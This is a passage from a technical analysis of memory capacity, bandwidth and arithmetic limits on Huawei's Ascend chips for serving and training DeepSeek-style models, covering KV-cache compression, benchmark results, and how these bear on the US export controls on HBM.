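Of the other chips, the 910C has the least margin. If software achieves only 80% of the chip's peak bandwidth, reading the full memory takes 50 ms. In that case, any time the chip spends waiting for other chips would make bandwidth the limit.

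Chinese and American chips with HBM take similar times to read their full memory because the stacks largely determine the ratio of capacity to bandwidth. Reading a full 16 GB stack of HBM2E takes about 35 ms, and reading a 48 GB stack of HBM4 takes about 29 ms at the speed Ma and Patterson give. Their 16 GB LPDDR module takes more than 300 ms. Adding more HBM stacks increases both capacity and bandwidth, while using taller stacks mainly increases capacity.

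### When decode reads only part of the memory

With few users, much of the memory is empty and only bandwidth limits speed. For a single user of a model with 8 billion parameters, reading the 16 GB of weights takes 10 ms on a 950PR and 4 ms on either version of the 950DT, even though the larger version has 48 GB more memory.

Sparse attention has the opposite effect, because a chip can fill its memory with caches and still generate text quickly. At 50 ms per token, the 950PR can read 62.5% of its memory in each step. If a model needs to read less than that, capacity becomes the limit even on this chip.

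The next table estimates how many users one chip can serve at 50 ms per token, with a 128K-token context for each user. It assumes each chip holds 30 GB of weights, reads all of them at every step, and reaches its peak bandwidth and 8-bit arithmetic speed. DeepSeek-V3 needs a 4.6 GB cache per user at 8 bits and reads all of it at every step, while V4.1-Flash needs about 0.12 GB and reads roughly 0.035 GB. The lowest number in each row is the limit.

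| Model and chip | Users that capacity allows | Users that bandwidth allows | Users that arithmetic allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 on the 950PR | 21 | 10 | 21 |
| V3 on the 950DT, 144 GB | 24 | 36 | 21 |
| V4.1-Flash on the 950PR | 820 | 1,430 | 1,560 |
| V4.1-Flash on the 950DT, 144 GB | 960 | 4,860 | 1,560 |

The 950PR can serve only half as many users as the 950DT with V3, but 85% as many with V4.1-Flash, despite having 40% of the bandwidth and no conventional HBM. Each V4.1-Flash step would take about 37 ms on the 950PR and 31 ms on the 950DT. With fewer users and slower steps, the cheaper 950PR would produce nearly 30% fewer tokens in total.

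These are upper limits, and the arithmetic figures for V4.1-Flash leave out attention. Sparse attention also reads many small, scattered entries, which usually wastes some bandwidth. The smallest block that the 950 can read from memory is 128 bytes, down from 512 in Huawei's earlier chips, which should reduce this waste.

The 950PR does much worse if users want faster responses. At 20 ms per token, reading the weights alone would take 19 ms, leaving time to read the caches of only about 57 users. The 950DT could still serve about 625 users, limited by arithmetic. Spreading the weights over more chips would help the 950PR, but its low bandwidth still makes it poorly suited to fast generation.

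Epoch AI notes that better algorithms could make alternatives to HBM more practical for China. The same algorithms would ease NVIDIA's memory constraints too.

### How multi-head latent attention changes the limit

V3's high arithmetic requirement comes from multi-head latent attention (MLA), which performs 242 operations per byte of cache at 16-bit precision. With an 8-bit cache and 8-bit arithmetic, this doubles to 484. Comparing these figures with the ridge points shows which resource limits attention when a chip serves many users with long texts.

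| Chip | Precision | MLA's operations per byte | Ridge point | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 16-bit | 242 | 175 | Arithmetic |
| Ascend 910C | 16-bit | 242 | 244 | About equal |
| Ascend 950PR | 8-bit | 484 | 625 | Bandwidth |
| Ascend 950DT | 8-bit | 484 | 250 | Arithmetic |
| H20 | 8-bit | 484 | 74 | Arithmetic |
| H100 | 8-bit | 484 | 591 | Bandwidth |
| B300 | 8-bit | 484 | 563 | Bandwidth |

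On the 950DT, MLA's calculations take almost twice as long as its memory reads, so more bandwidth would not speed it up. More capacity would let the chip serve more users at once but would not increase their combined output. Grouped-query attention with eight groups performs so few operations per byte read that bandwidth limits it on every chip in the table.

Model developers can adjust this balance by changing the number of query heads. Zadouri and colleagues show that MLA's arithmetic intensity at 16 bits is roughly twice that number. At 8 bits, a version with 64 heads instead of V3's 128 would perform 242 operations per byte, close to the 950DT's ridge point of 250.

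Moving to 4-bit numbers would also help, since both Ascend 950s calculate twice as fast in 4 bits as in 8. But the 950s may not match the accuracy that Ni and colleagues achieved with a 4-bit cache. That cache used NVIDIA's format, which has a separate scaling factor for every 16 numbers. The 950s support MXFP4, which has one for every 32 and requires it to be a power of two.

Multi-token prediction, which drafts several tokens and checks them together, can ease a bandwidth limit. If a model produces 1.8 tokens per step on average, a target of 50 ms per token allows steps of 90 ms, long enough for a 950PR to read its entire memory. This works only while the chip has arithmetic speed to spare. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that in tests of DeepSeek-V4 on AMD's chips, drafting helped less when the chips served large batches. With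 MLA, checking even two tokens at once would make arithmetic the limit on the 950PR.

### Why Huawei makes two versions of the Ascend 950

Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode and training. Xu said prefill needs a lot of computing power but less memory bandwidth, so a chip with cheaper memory could do the job at a much lower cost. The 950PR is also meant for recommendation systems, which have similar requirements.

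A chip's ridge point determines how many tokens it must process together to make full use of its arithmetic units. Each 8-bit weight is used in two operations per token, so the 950PR needs about 313 tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert must receive that many. V3 sends each token to 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so it needs a batch of about 10,000 tokens on the 950PR and 4,000 on the 950DT.

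Prompts from AI agents are often longer than that, but much of their text may already be cached. SGLang's setup uses inputs of 64K tokens, 90% of them cached, which leaves about 6,500 to process. A 950PR would have to combine two such requests to reach its full speed.

After prefill, the KV cache has to move to a decode chip. Epoch AI puts the 950's connection to other chips at 1 TB per second in each direction. At that speed, V3's 4.6 GB cache for 128K tokens would take about 5 ms to transfer, which is short enough to make it practical to use different chips for the two stages.

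Xu described both memories as Huawei's own HBM. Epoch AI doubts this for the 950PR, partly because a purported photograph of the chip shows memory modules too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The chip was also in mass production in early 2026, when CXMT could make large amounts of LPDDR but very little HBM.

The 950PR's memory must still be faster than ordinary LPDDR modules, because reading all of it takes 80 ms, compared with more than 300 ms for Ma and Patterson's module. Huawei could get this speed from many small LPDDR chips, each with its own connection, or from the custom memory that Epoch AI suggests CXMT may have designed.

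The split lets Huawei use its scarce HBM where it makes the most difference. If each 950PR had 96 GB of HBM, the 750,000 expected in 2026 would need about 72 million GB, three times the amount of domestic HBM that Epoch AI expects to go into Huawei's chips that year.

NVIDIA's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell has the same bandwidth and 4-bit speed as Huawei's 950PR. Epoch AI suspects that American labs may also be using it for prefill, so this kind of chip could make sense for that work even without export controls. Huawei is continuing the approach in its next generation. The 960PR will have twice the 4-bit speed previously expected, according to *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026).

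### The case that bandwidth is the harder limit

Ordinary DRAM, SSDs and sharding can all make up for missing capacity, but none of them gives the arithmetic units faster access to active data. Bandwidth also has a more direct effect on output. If a chip's memory is full, decode reads all of it and arithmetic is not the limit, then

tokens per second = bandwidth × (1 − weights ÷ capacity) ÷ cache per user.

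Doubling the bandwidth of a 144 GB chip that holds 30 GB of weights doubles its output, while doubling its capacity raises output by only 13%. The extra capacity lets it serve more than twice as many users, but each step takes twice as long because the chip has to read twice as much data.

A country with a fixed supply of HBM could get more total output by putting less memory on each chip. With 24 million GB, Huawei could make 250,000 of the 96 GB version of the 950DT or about 167,000 with 144 GB. The formula gives each 96 GB chip 13% less output, but there would be 50% more of them, so their total output would be 30% higher. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will ship the 96 GB version in 2026.

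Huawei's later designs also increase bandwidth more than capacity. In 2025, Xu said the Ascend 960 would double both. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026) reports that the 960DT will have 288 GB of memory, twice as much as the 950DT, and 9.6 TB per second of bandwidth, 2.4 times as much. Reading its full memory would take 30 ms, compared with 36 ms for the 950DT.

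Huawei's researchers seem to have followed the same approach in designing their custom memory. According to Peddie, its extra-wide connection serves only five bonded layers, while CXMT's HBM3 has eight layers of DRAM. A wide connection to a short stack gives a lot of bandwidth per gigabyte.

The 950DT may not reach its advertised bandwidth with Chinese memory. The 96 GB version has room for four stacks, which would deliver only 3.3 TB per second in total at the standard HBM3 speed of 819 GB per second each. CXMT's HBM3E reportedly performed more like HBM3 in tests. If Huawei has to use memory of that speed, the chip's output would fall by 18% on tasks limited by bandwidth.

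### The case that capacity is the harder limit

At moderate speeds, Chinese chips with HBM run out of memory capacity before bandwidth. Extra capacity also becomes far more valuable when weights take up most of a chip's memory, as they do when a company runs a large model on only a few chips. If each 950DT had to hold 80 GB of weights, the 96 GB version would have 16 GB left for caches, while the 144 GB version would have 64 GB. By the same formula, the 144 GB version would produce 2.7 times as many tokens. With a fixed supply of HBM, making only the 144 GB version would mean fewer chips but 78% more total output than making only the 96 GB version.

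A shortage of capacity can also delay the first response. Ni and colleagues tested this on NVIDIA Rubin chips by replaying recorded coding sessions with DeepSeek-R1. Each prefill chip had 43 GiB for 8-bit caches. When that was full, the system deleted older caches and had to recompute them later. As the number of sessions rose from 32 to 64, the share of input tokens available from the cache fell from 88% to 54%, and the 90th-percentile wait for the first token rose from 12 seconds to nearly three minutes.

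A 4-bit cache held 60% more tokens in the same space. With 48 sessions, it cut the wait from 108 seconds to 31. These results suggest that capacity matters for prefill chips as well as decode chips. Xu argued that prefill needs little local memory if other layers of storage are available, but Ni and colleagues' system recomputed deleted caches instead of fetching them from storage.

Huawei's customers have also run short of memory capacity. *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (Downing, 2026) reports that the model moves its KV cache to SSDs to get around the chip's HBM limits. Huawei has also asked 960DT buyers to supply their own HBM, but this is weaker evidence of a capacity shortage because a missing HBM stack reduces bandwidth as well.

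Capacity is often the first limit a provider reaches, but it is usually easier to relieve than bandwidth. Providers can reduce their bandwidth needs mainly by using a model that reads less data at each step. Extra bandwidth matters less for models that already do this, such as V4.1-Flash, and arithmetic speed may become their next limit.

### Sharing memory across hundreds of chips

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs, with a combined 49 TB of HBM. Connecting chips doesn't change the ratio of capacity to bandwidth, so reading all the memory still takes 40 ms. But each chip holds and reads fewer weights, which leaves more capacity and bandwidth for users' caches.

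The table shows the effect for DeepSeek-V3 with 8-bit weights. The experts, which have about 654 billion parameters in total, are spread across the chips, and each chip has its own copy of the other 17 billion.

| 910Cs sharing the model | Weights per chip | Left for caches | Time to read weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99 GB | 29 GB | 31 ms |
| 32 | 37 GB | 91 GB | 12 ms |
| 128 | 22 GB | 106 GB | 7 ms |
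| 384 | 19 GB | 109 GB | 6 ms |

If memory is the only limit, moving from 8 chips to 32 triples the output per chip. Going from 32 to 384 adds only about 20%, because the weights that every chip needs start to dominate memory use. Shan and colleagues say the same technique is the main reason NVIDIA's GB300 systems, which connect 72 chips, perform strongly.

Sharing weights this widely makes the 96 GB version of the 950DT more practical, but it requires many users and a fast network. Each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back in nearly every layer. According to Epoch AI, all 384 chips in a CloudMatrix can communicate at their full 0.4 TB per second at the same time. Huawei's planned system of 8,192 950DTs can't do this because it links chips within racks, then within groups of 1,024, then across groups, so distant chips have to share connections that may become congested.

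A chip also can't read its neighbours' HBM as fast as its own. A 910C receives data from other chips at one-eighth of the speed of its local memory, and a 950DT at a quarter. That is too slow for reading an active cache at every step, but much faster than the 64 GB per second of a PCIe 5 link. Spare HBM on other chips is therefore a good place for caches that users may soon need again.

### Training

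Training is less likely to be limited by bandwidth, because each read of the weights serves thousands of tokens. Zhang and Su's set-up for DeepSeek-V3 allows a rough comparison of memory and computing time. Each accelerator produces 3.2 GB of activations for a sequence of 4,096 tokens, not counting attention scores. A 910C would take about 2 ms to write these activations to memory and read them back once, but at least 36 ms to do its share of the calculations with the weights.

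Actual memory traffic is heavier because some intermediate results pass through memory several times and operations such as normalization do very little arithmetic per byte. These operations may be one reason Huawei assigns training to the 950DT. Xu said training, like decode, needs high memory bandwidth and fast connections between chips.

Capacity isn't the main obstacle for a large training cluster either, because a lab that needs thousands of chips for their arithmetic speed also gets plenty of memory. For the same 16-bit arithmetic speed, the 910C has about twice as much memory as the H100, and the 950DT has about 3.5 times as much. Arithmetic speed and the network are more likely to determine how long training takes.

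Reinforcement learning is an exception because, while the model generates answers, the chips face the same capacity and bandwidth limits as when serving users.

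## What has been shown on Chinese accelerators?

A chip's peak speed is only an upper limit on its performance. Tests on Huawei's Ascend chips give a better idea of how fast real systems run and what slows them down, although Huawei itself produced the most detailed results.

### DeepSeek-R1 on CloudMatrix 384

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that hosts AI models, ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 Ascend 910Cs. R1 has the same design as V3. The test used 96 of the 910Cs for prefill and 160 for decode. Each 910C contains two dies, and each of the 320 decode dies held one expert from every mixture-of-experts layer.

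The engineers converted most of the model's arithmetic to 8-bit integers without retraining it. The converted model scored at most 0.8 points lower than DeepSeek's own service on each of 16 benchmarks. The table shows the decode results for different text lengths and time limits.

| Time limit per token | Prompt and output, tokens | Users per chip | Actual time per token | Tokens per second per chip |
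|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 1,024 + 1,024 | 128 | 46.8 ms | 2,733 |
| 50 ms | 2,048 + 256 | 112 | 47.4 ms | 2,360 |
| 50 ms | 4,096 + 256 | 96 | 49.4 ms | 1,943 |
| 30 ms | 4,096 + 256 | 24 | 24.6 ms | 974 |
| 15 ms | 4,096 + 256 | 8 | 14.9 ms | 538 |

The model used multi-token prediction to draft one extra token per step, and these speeds depend on Zuo and colleagues' assumption that 70% of the drafts were correct. If only half were correct, the result for 96 users would fall to about 1,710 tokens per second, and the time per token would rise to 56 ms, which is over the limit.

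Zuo and colleagues say shorter texts allowed larger batches because their caches are smaller, but memory does not seem to have been full. Going by V3's dimensions, each chip in the 96-user test held about 34 GB of weights and up to 28 GB of cache, for a total of up to 62 GB, or about half its capacity. Each step produced 1.7 tokens per user, so it lasted about 84 ms. Reading 62 GB takes 19 ms, and the arithmetic would take about 27 ms at peak speed. Much of the remaining time probably went to communication between chips and to operations that ran below peak speed.

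Huawei's software used the hardware well in tests of single operations. Its attention program reached 65% of peak arithmetic speed when arithmetic was the limit and 84% of peak memory bandwidth when bandwidth was. DeepSeek's equivalent program for NVIDIA's H800 reached 67% and 90%.

DeepSeek's best published result on the H800 was 2,325 tokens per second per chip, also at about 50 ms per token but with 128 users. The 910C's output was 16% lower. Zuo and colleagues emphasise that the 910C produced 10% more tokens than the H800 relative to its peak arithmetic speed. That comparison favours the 910C because its 8-bit arithmetic is about a quarter slower than the H800's, while its memory bandwidth is almost the same. Relative to bandwidth, its output was 13% lower.

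The prefill rate in the paper's abstract, 6,688 tokens per second per chip, is a projection that assumes the work is spread perfectly among the experts. The measured rate was 5,655, for prompts of 4,096 tokens.

The test also supports keeping KV caches in host memory. When 90% of each prompt was already in a shared store, prefill throughput was 2.28 times as high as without the store, and the wait for the first token fell by 59%. Reading the caches over CloudMatrix's fast internal network gave up to 1.52 times the throughput of reading them over the ordinary data-centre network.

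Huawei's cloud division later reported a higher decode speed. In *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), each of 144 chips served 120 users at 50 ms per token, producing 2,400 tokens per second. Sending tokens to their experts and collecting the results took about 36% of the time, even though the system was built around fast connections.

Neither test shows how well the 910C handles long texts. A 128K-token text needs 32 times as much cache as a 4,096-token one, so at 16-bit precision each chip in Zuo and colleagues' set-up would have room for only about 10 users with texts that long.

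### A test outside Huawei

A university researcher had a much harder time with public software. In *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, Yu (2026) describes running DeepSeek-V4-Flash with vLLM-Ascend, a version of vLLM for Huawei's chips, on a server with 16 Ascend 910 devices of 64 GB each. Yu used the model to grade other models' answers, and a second version of the model to answer questions about images.

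Total output peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests. With six, requests piled up, each stream ran at about a fifth of its earlier speed, and total output fell. Yu blames the scheduler and the library of basic operations, which did not make good use of large batches. Memory capacity was not the obvious cause, since the 8-bit model took up about 300 GB of the server's 1,024 GB.

Running the two models took 12 software patches in total. One error silently corrupted the image model's output when its layers were split into two pipeline stages. Yu also turned off several speed features, including a faster way of sending tokens to experts, and found it safest to leave multi-token prediction off. Memory-addressing faults sometimes crashed the service under heavy load, so a separate program checked it every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary.

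Both models eventually worked correctly, and the image model matched or exceeded its reference scores. Yu describes the speed measurements as rough, and they cover one server and one software version. They don't disprove Huawei's results, which came from a much larger system with specially written software, but they suggest that in mid-2026 an ordinary user could not expect similar performance from the public software.

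### Moving DeepSeek's code to Ascend

DeepSeek's methods are easier to move to Ascend than its code. The time-critical parts of an AI system are kernels, small programs that run directly on the accelerator. DeepSeek wrote many of its kernels for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, so they cannot run on Ascend chips, which use Huawei's CANN platform. For CloudMatrix, Huawei replaced DeepSeek's FlashMLA and DeepEP with its own kernels for multi-head latent attention and communication between experts.

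Some of the Huawei replacements were faster. With 256 dies sharing the experts, collecting the experts' results took 149 microseconds on CloudMatrix and 360 on H800s. CloudMatrix's faster network accounts for much of the difference.

DeepSeek began publishing its own Ascend versions of its tools on September 30, 2026. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that the release covered FlashMLA, DeepEP, the matrix-multiplication library DeepGEMM and several other tools. It also added Ascend support to TileLang, a language for writing kernels without programming every hardware detail. DeepSeek put the Ascend versions of DeepEP and DeepGEMM in separate repositories from the NVIDIA versions.

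Shan and Patel consider Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. Their view is much more favourable than Yu's, but they looked at newer software, a newer chip (the Ascend 950PR), and code from DeepSeek's own engineers, whose skills most users do not have.

### DeepSeek's service on the Ascend 950

In December 2026, DeepSeek also released the code it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Ascend for its customers, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The release includes memory management and scheduling as well as kernels, according to Faisal's *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (2026). The licence allows commercial use, so other companies can run the code on their own Ascend 950s and check its performance.

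DeepSeek published figures from two hours of operation on December 1. Requests contained an average of 98,000 input tokens, and the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds. Each card brought in about 118 yuan (roughly $17) an hour.

The wait is probably short because some of the text was cached. V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters per token in prefill, so processing 98,000 new tokens would take one Ascend 950 about 1.6 seconds at its peak 8-bit speed. The service must have reused much of the text, split the work among several chips, or both.

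DeepSeek's revenue figures are better evidence of practical use than a laboratory benchmark, because the chips were handling real traffic with long prompts. They are weaker evidence of efficiency, because revenue depends on DeepSeek's prices and on how much of the input was cached, and can't be converted into tokens per second without more information. DeepSeek also reported the figures itself and chose the two-hour period.

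### Training Pangu Ultra MoE

Huawei's best-documented large training run is for a model with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active per token. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes its training on about 6,000 Ascend chips, apparently 910Bs. The design closely resembles DeepSeek-V3's, with 61 layers, 256 experts per layer and multi-head latent attention. Huawei's Pangu team chose the dimensions by simulating about 10,000 designs on the 910B.

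The usual measure of training efficiency is model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that goes into the model's own calculations, excluding recomputation. Huawei raised MFU from 18.9% to 30.0%. The table shows the contribution of each change, calculated from the relative gains in the paper.

| Change | MFU afterwards | Gain over previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 18.9% | – |
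| Finer recomputation and swapping | 21.9% | 16% |
| Communication overlapped with arithmetic | 24.3% | 11% |
| Fewer delays from host processors | 28.2% | 16% |
| Several operations combined into one kernel | 30.0% | 6% |

The memory-saving methods raised the speed because they replaced a method that recomputed entire layers. They recompute only the keys and values in attention, the rearranged inputs to the experts, and the activation function inside each expert. They move some of the experts' outputs to host memory because recomputing them would take too long.

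Memory was therefore one of several limits. The other gains came from hiding network delays and improving software, and together they were larger.

*Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) describes a smaller Huawei model that needed neither fine-grained recomputation nor swapping, because it stored fewer activations. The other improvements raised its MFU by 35% relative to the starting point.

Training on these chips was slow, even at 30% MFU. The system processed 1.46 million tokens per second, or about 240 per chip. DeepSeek reports that V3, a model of similar size, took 180,000 H800 hours per trillion tokens, which works out to about 1,540 tokens per second per chip. The H800s were faster mainly because they perform 16-bit arithmetic about 3.5 times as fast as the slowest 910B, and because DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic in the faster 8-bit format. At Huawei's rate, 6,000 chips would need almost four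 months to process V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens.

In Huawei's tests, the finished model performed about as well as DeepSeek-R1, scoring 81.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition (R1 scored 79.8%) and 83.5% on MMLU-Pro (R1 scored 84.0%). All of these results come from Huawei. China Telecom has also trained large models on Ascend, but that does not confirm Pangu's speed.

*LM-SimBench* (2026) includes a small test of recomputation on eight NVIDIA V100s and eight Huawei Ascend 910Bs, using models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Recomputation reduced peak memory and lengthened the training step in all nine pairs of set-ups, on both chips. The V100s typically needed 23–30% less memory than the Ascends for the same set-up, so a memory budget calculated for NVIDIA's chips may be too small for Huawei's.

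### Further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes post-training DeepSeek's released V4-Pro model on Ascend 910Cs to solve planning and scheduling problems. Post-training adjusts a finished model with far less data than the original training. The researchers updated all 1.6 trillion parameters, and the model's average score on four tests of such problems rose from 70.2% to 77.3%.

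It may be the same project that Chinese officials publicised in June. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reported that the Shenzhen government said the work was done on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend chips. If it is the same project, Huawei's role means the result is not fully independent of the vendor.

The published software the researchers started with reached only 11.7% MFU. Their final version reached 34.2%, slightly higher than Pangu Ultra MoE.

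Communication took up 52% of the chips' working time in the original set-up. Sending tokens to experts, which the CloudMatrix network handles well, accounted for only about a seventh of that communication time. Most of the rest came from splitting individual layers among dies and passing results between pipeline stages.

Limited memory caused some of that traffic. Each 910C die has 64 GB, and the simplest way to fit the model was to split every layer among four dies, which had to exchange results constantly. The researchers reduced this to two dies for attention and stopped splitting individual experts. They also rejected a pipeline schedule DeepSeek had used, because it would have nearly doubled the memory needed for weights and gradients.

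They moved the optimizer values to host memory to free more HBM. ZeRO-Offload runs the optimizer on the server's ordinary processor, but here the Ascend chip does the update, one block at a time. While it updates one block, it fetches the next from host memory and sends the previous one back. The freed HBM can hold larger batches, or more activations so that fewer have to be recomputed.

Sparse attention was another bottleneck. Its operations took about a quarter of the computing time, more than all the large matrix multiplications in the experts and elsewhere in the network. In the slowest operation, the backward pass, the chip's vector units were calculating only 9.5% of the time. The kernel spent most of its time moving scattered cache entries and computing their addresses. A model with this kind of attention is therefore hard to train efficiently on Ascend without specially written kernels.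 The researchers used an AI agent to rewrite some of the kernels.

### Did DeepSeek train its own models on Ascend?

In August 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had been unable to complete a successful training run for R2, the planned successor to R1, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Chinese authorities had reportedly encouraged the company to use the chips, and Huawei had sent engineers to help. According to the newspaper, DeepSeek went back to NVIDIA's chips for training and kept Ascend for inference (running the model). The newspaper's unnamed sources cited unstable chips, slow connections and weaker software as common problems with Chinese hardware, but did not single out a lack of memory.

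There is good evidence that DeepSeek used Ascend for some of its engineering work on V4. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the company used both NVIDIA and Ascend hardware to test its method for spreading experts across chips. The method divides the experts into small groups, called waves. While the chips compute one wave, they receive the tokens for the next and send out the results of the previous one.

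This was 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as software that performs these steps separately for general inference, and up to 1.96 times as fast for work that needs quick responses, such as generating answers in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek does not give separate figures for the two platforms, so the speed-up on Ascend alone is unknown. It released only the CUDA version of the code with the paper.

Ascend's fast network should suit the method. For V4-Pro, DeepSeek calculates that arithmetic can completely hide communication if

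peak arithmetic speed ÷ network bandwidth ≤ 6,144 operations per byte.

The 910C's ratio is about 3,800 for 8-bit arithmetic, and the Ascend 950's is about 1,000. The network should therefore not be the bottleneck for this part of the model on either chip if the software works as intended.

None of this shows that DeepSeek trained V4 on Ascend. Press claims that it trained the model entirely on Huawei's chips have no primary source. The paper's description of its kernels also refers repeatedly to features of NVIDIA's chips and software, although that doesn't rule out some training on other hardware.

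Later reporting is consistent with this. In June, Feng (2026) wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were still struggling with training. In November, Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that DeepSeek planned to train its next model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950. Li described this as a possible extension of DeepSeek and Huawei's work together from inference to full training.

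## Do the savings make up for the missing memory?

How much HBM a smaller KV cache saves depends on how much of the memory the cache filled in the first place. If the cache takes up a share f of the HBM and developers make it c times smaller, the same service needs

share of memory needed = (1 − f) + f/c.

Suppose the cache takes up 60% of the HBM and compression makes it ten times smaller. The service then needs 40% + 6% = 46% of the memory it needed before. Cache compression doesn't shrink the other 40%, which is nearly all weights, so it can't bring the total below 40%.

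### The same service in less memory

The table shows the formula's results for three reductions DeepSeek has achieved: fourfold from V4-Flash to V4.1-Flash, tenfold from V3.2 to V4-Pro, and 79-fold from V3 to V4.1-Flash. The calculation keeps the size of the weights constant, although it changed too.

| Share of HBM filled by the cache | Cache 4 times smaller | 10 times smaller | 79 times smaller | Minimum |
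|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 78% | 73% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 55% | 46% | 41% | 40% |
| 90% | 33% | 19% | 11% | 10% |

Most of the savings come from the first few steps. In the middle row, going from a tenfold to a 79-fold reduction saves only another five percentage points. Storing the weights in half as many bits would then save 20 more.

The cache's share of memory depends on how many chips a provider spreads the model across. When eight Ascend 910Cs share DeepSeek-V3, weights take up 99 of each chip's 128 GB, so even eliminating the cache would save less than a quarter of the memory. With 32 chips, caches can fill 71% of the memory, and compression can save far more. A small company that runs a large model on one server therefore gains the least from compression. Cache compression also doesn't shrink the weights, gradients and optimizer values that fill memory during training.

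### More users in the same memory

A provider can also serve more people with the same chips. If each cache is a tenth the size, ten times as many fit in the same memory, but the chip still has to read and process them fast enough.

The table shows the effect for DeepSeek-V3 on the Ascend 950, under the same assumptions as the earlier estimates for this chip: 30 GB of weights per chip, a 128K-token context for each user, 8-bit numbers and 50 ms per token. A further assumption is that developers shrink the cache by merging tokens, which also reduces the attention arithmetic tenfold.

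| Chip | Users with the original cache | Capacity then allows | Bandwidth then allows | Arithmetic then allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 10 | 212 | 108 | 168 |
| Ascend 950DT, 96 GB | 14 | 143 | 369 | 168 |
| Ascend 950DT, 144 GB | 21 | 247 | 369 | 168 |

The 950PR and the smaller 950DT get roughly the full tenfold increase. The larger 950DT goes from 21 users to 168, an eightfold increase. Its arithmetic speed keeps it from serving more, even though a third of its cache space is still empty.

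Other ways of shrinking the cache can help less. Storing each value in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the cache's size but doesn't change the number of attention operations. If the chip still calculates in 8 bits, the 950PR can serve 21 users instead of 10, but the 144 GB version of the 950DT stays at 21 because it was already limited by how fast it can do arithmetic.

### Comparing the savings with the HBM gap

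Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, or about 20 times if stockpiled and smuggled stacks are included. Dividing these ratios by the memory savings assumes that NVIDIA's customers make no savings of their own. On that assumption, a technique that cuts a service's memory needs to 46% gets 2.2 times as much use from each gigabyte and would reduce the 20-fold gap to 9-fold. Serving ten times as many users per chip would seem to reduce the 20-fold gap to twofold.

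But the 46% is the memory needed for a fixed amount of service, while the tenfold increase is the extra service a fixed amount of memory can provide. The second result is larger because the weights are already in memory and each new user adds only a cache. The extra capacity is useful only if the provider has ten times as many users to serve.

The HBM gap, by contrast, mainly determines how many accelerators each company can build. If a company has enough HBM for 250,000 Ascend 950DTs, compression doesn't let it build more.

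Software can raise that number only if it lets Huawei use less HBM per chip, or none. The 950PR, which has no conventional HBM, falls far behind the larger 950DT when running V3 but comes close to it when running V4.1-Flash. Compression has therefore made the 950PR much more useful, though mainly for services that can accept moderate speeds.

### Did scarcity produce these methods?

Chinese state media often present the export controls as self-defeating. Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) reported the commerce ministry's complaint that the United States was abusing export controls and harming the global chip industry. The newspaper also ran a commentary on the chip restrictions headlined "Higher walls, stronger innovation".

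Similar arguments spread in the United States after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two claims by commentators: that DeepSeek's efficiency showed the controls had failed, and that leading AI no longer required huge numbers of advanced chips. CSIS saw some merit in the first but rejected the second. It attributed much of DeepSeek's success to flaws in the 2022 controls, which had let Chinese companies buy large numbers of NVIDIA's H800s for about a year.

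Epoch AI argues that a shortage of computing power gives Chinese labs a strong reason to adapt their software closely to the hardware. As the labs move more work to Huawei's Ascend chips, they expose faults that Huawei can fix, and the company learns early what new models will need. Epoch AI thinks this process has only just begun, and notes that Chinese labs still choose NVIDIA's chips when they can get them.

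The timing suggests that memory-saving methods were not simply a response to the export controls. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in May 2024, seven months before the HBM rule. The H800s it used to train V3 had the same memory bandwidth as the H100 but slower connections between chips. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who pointed out that many of DeepSeek's improvements were suited to those slower connections. Sharded optimizers and selective recomputation came from Microsoft and NVIDIA, which faced no such restrictions.

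DeepSeek gives a commercial reason for V4.1-Flash's small cache. AI agents carry long histories from step to step, and storing and moving the caches for those histories had become a major cost. American labs have the same problem. The export controls may have made Chinese labs work harder on it, but there's no good evidence that the methods exist only because of the controls.

China's industrial plans call for making the hardware domestically rather than relying on software to replace it. According to CSIS, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies. Their goal was for China to be more than 70% self-sufficient across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028.

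### The case that HBM still limits chip production

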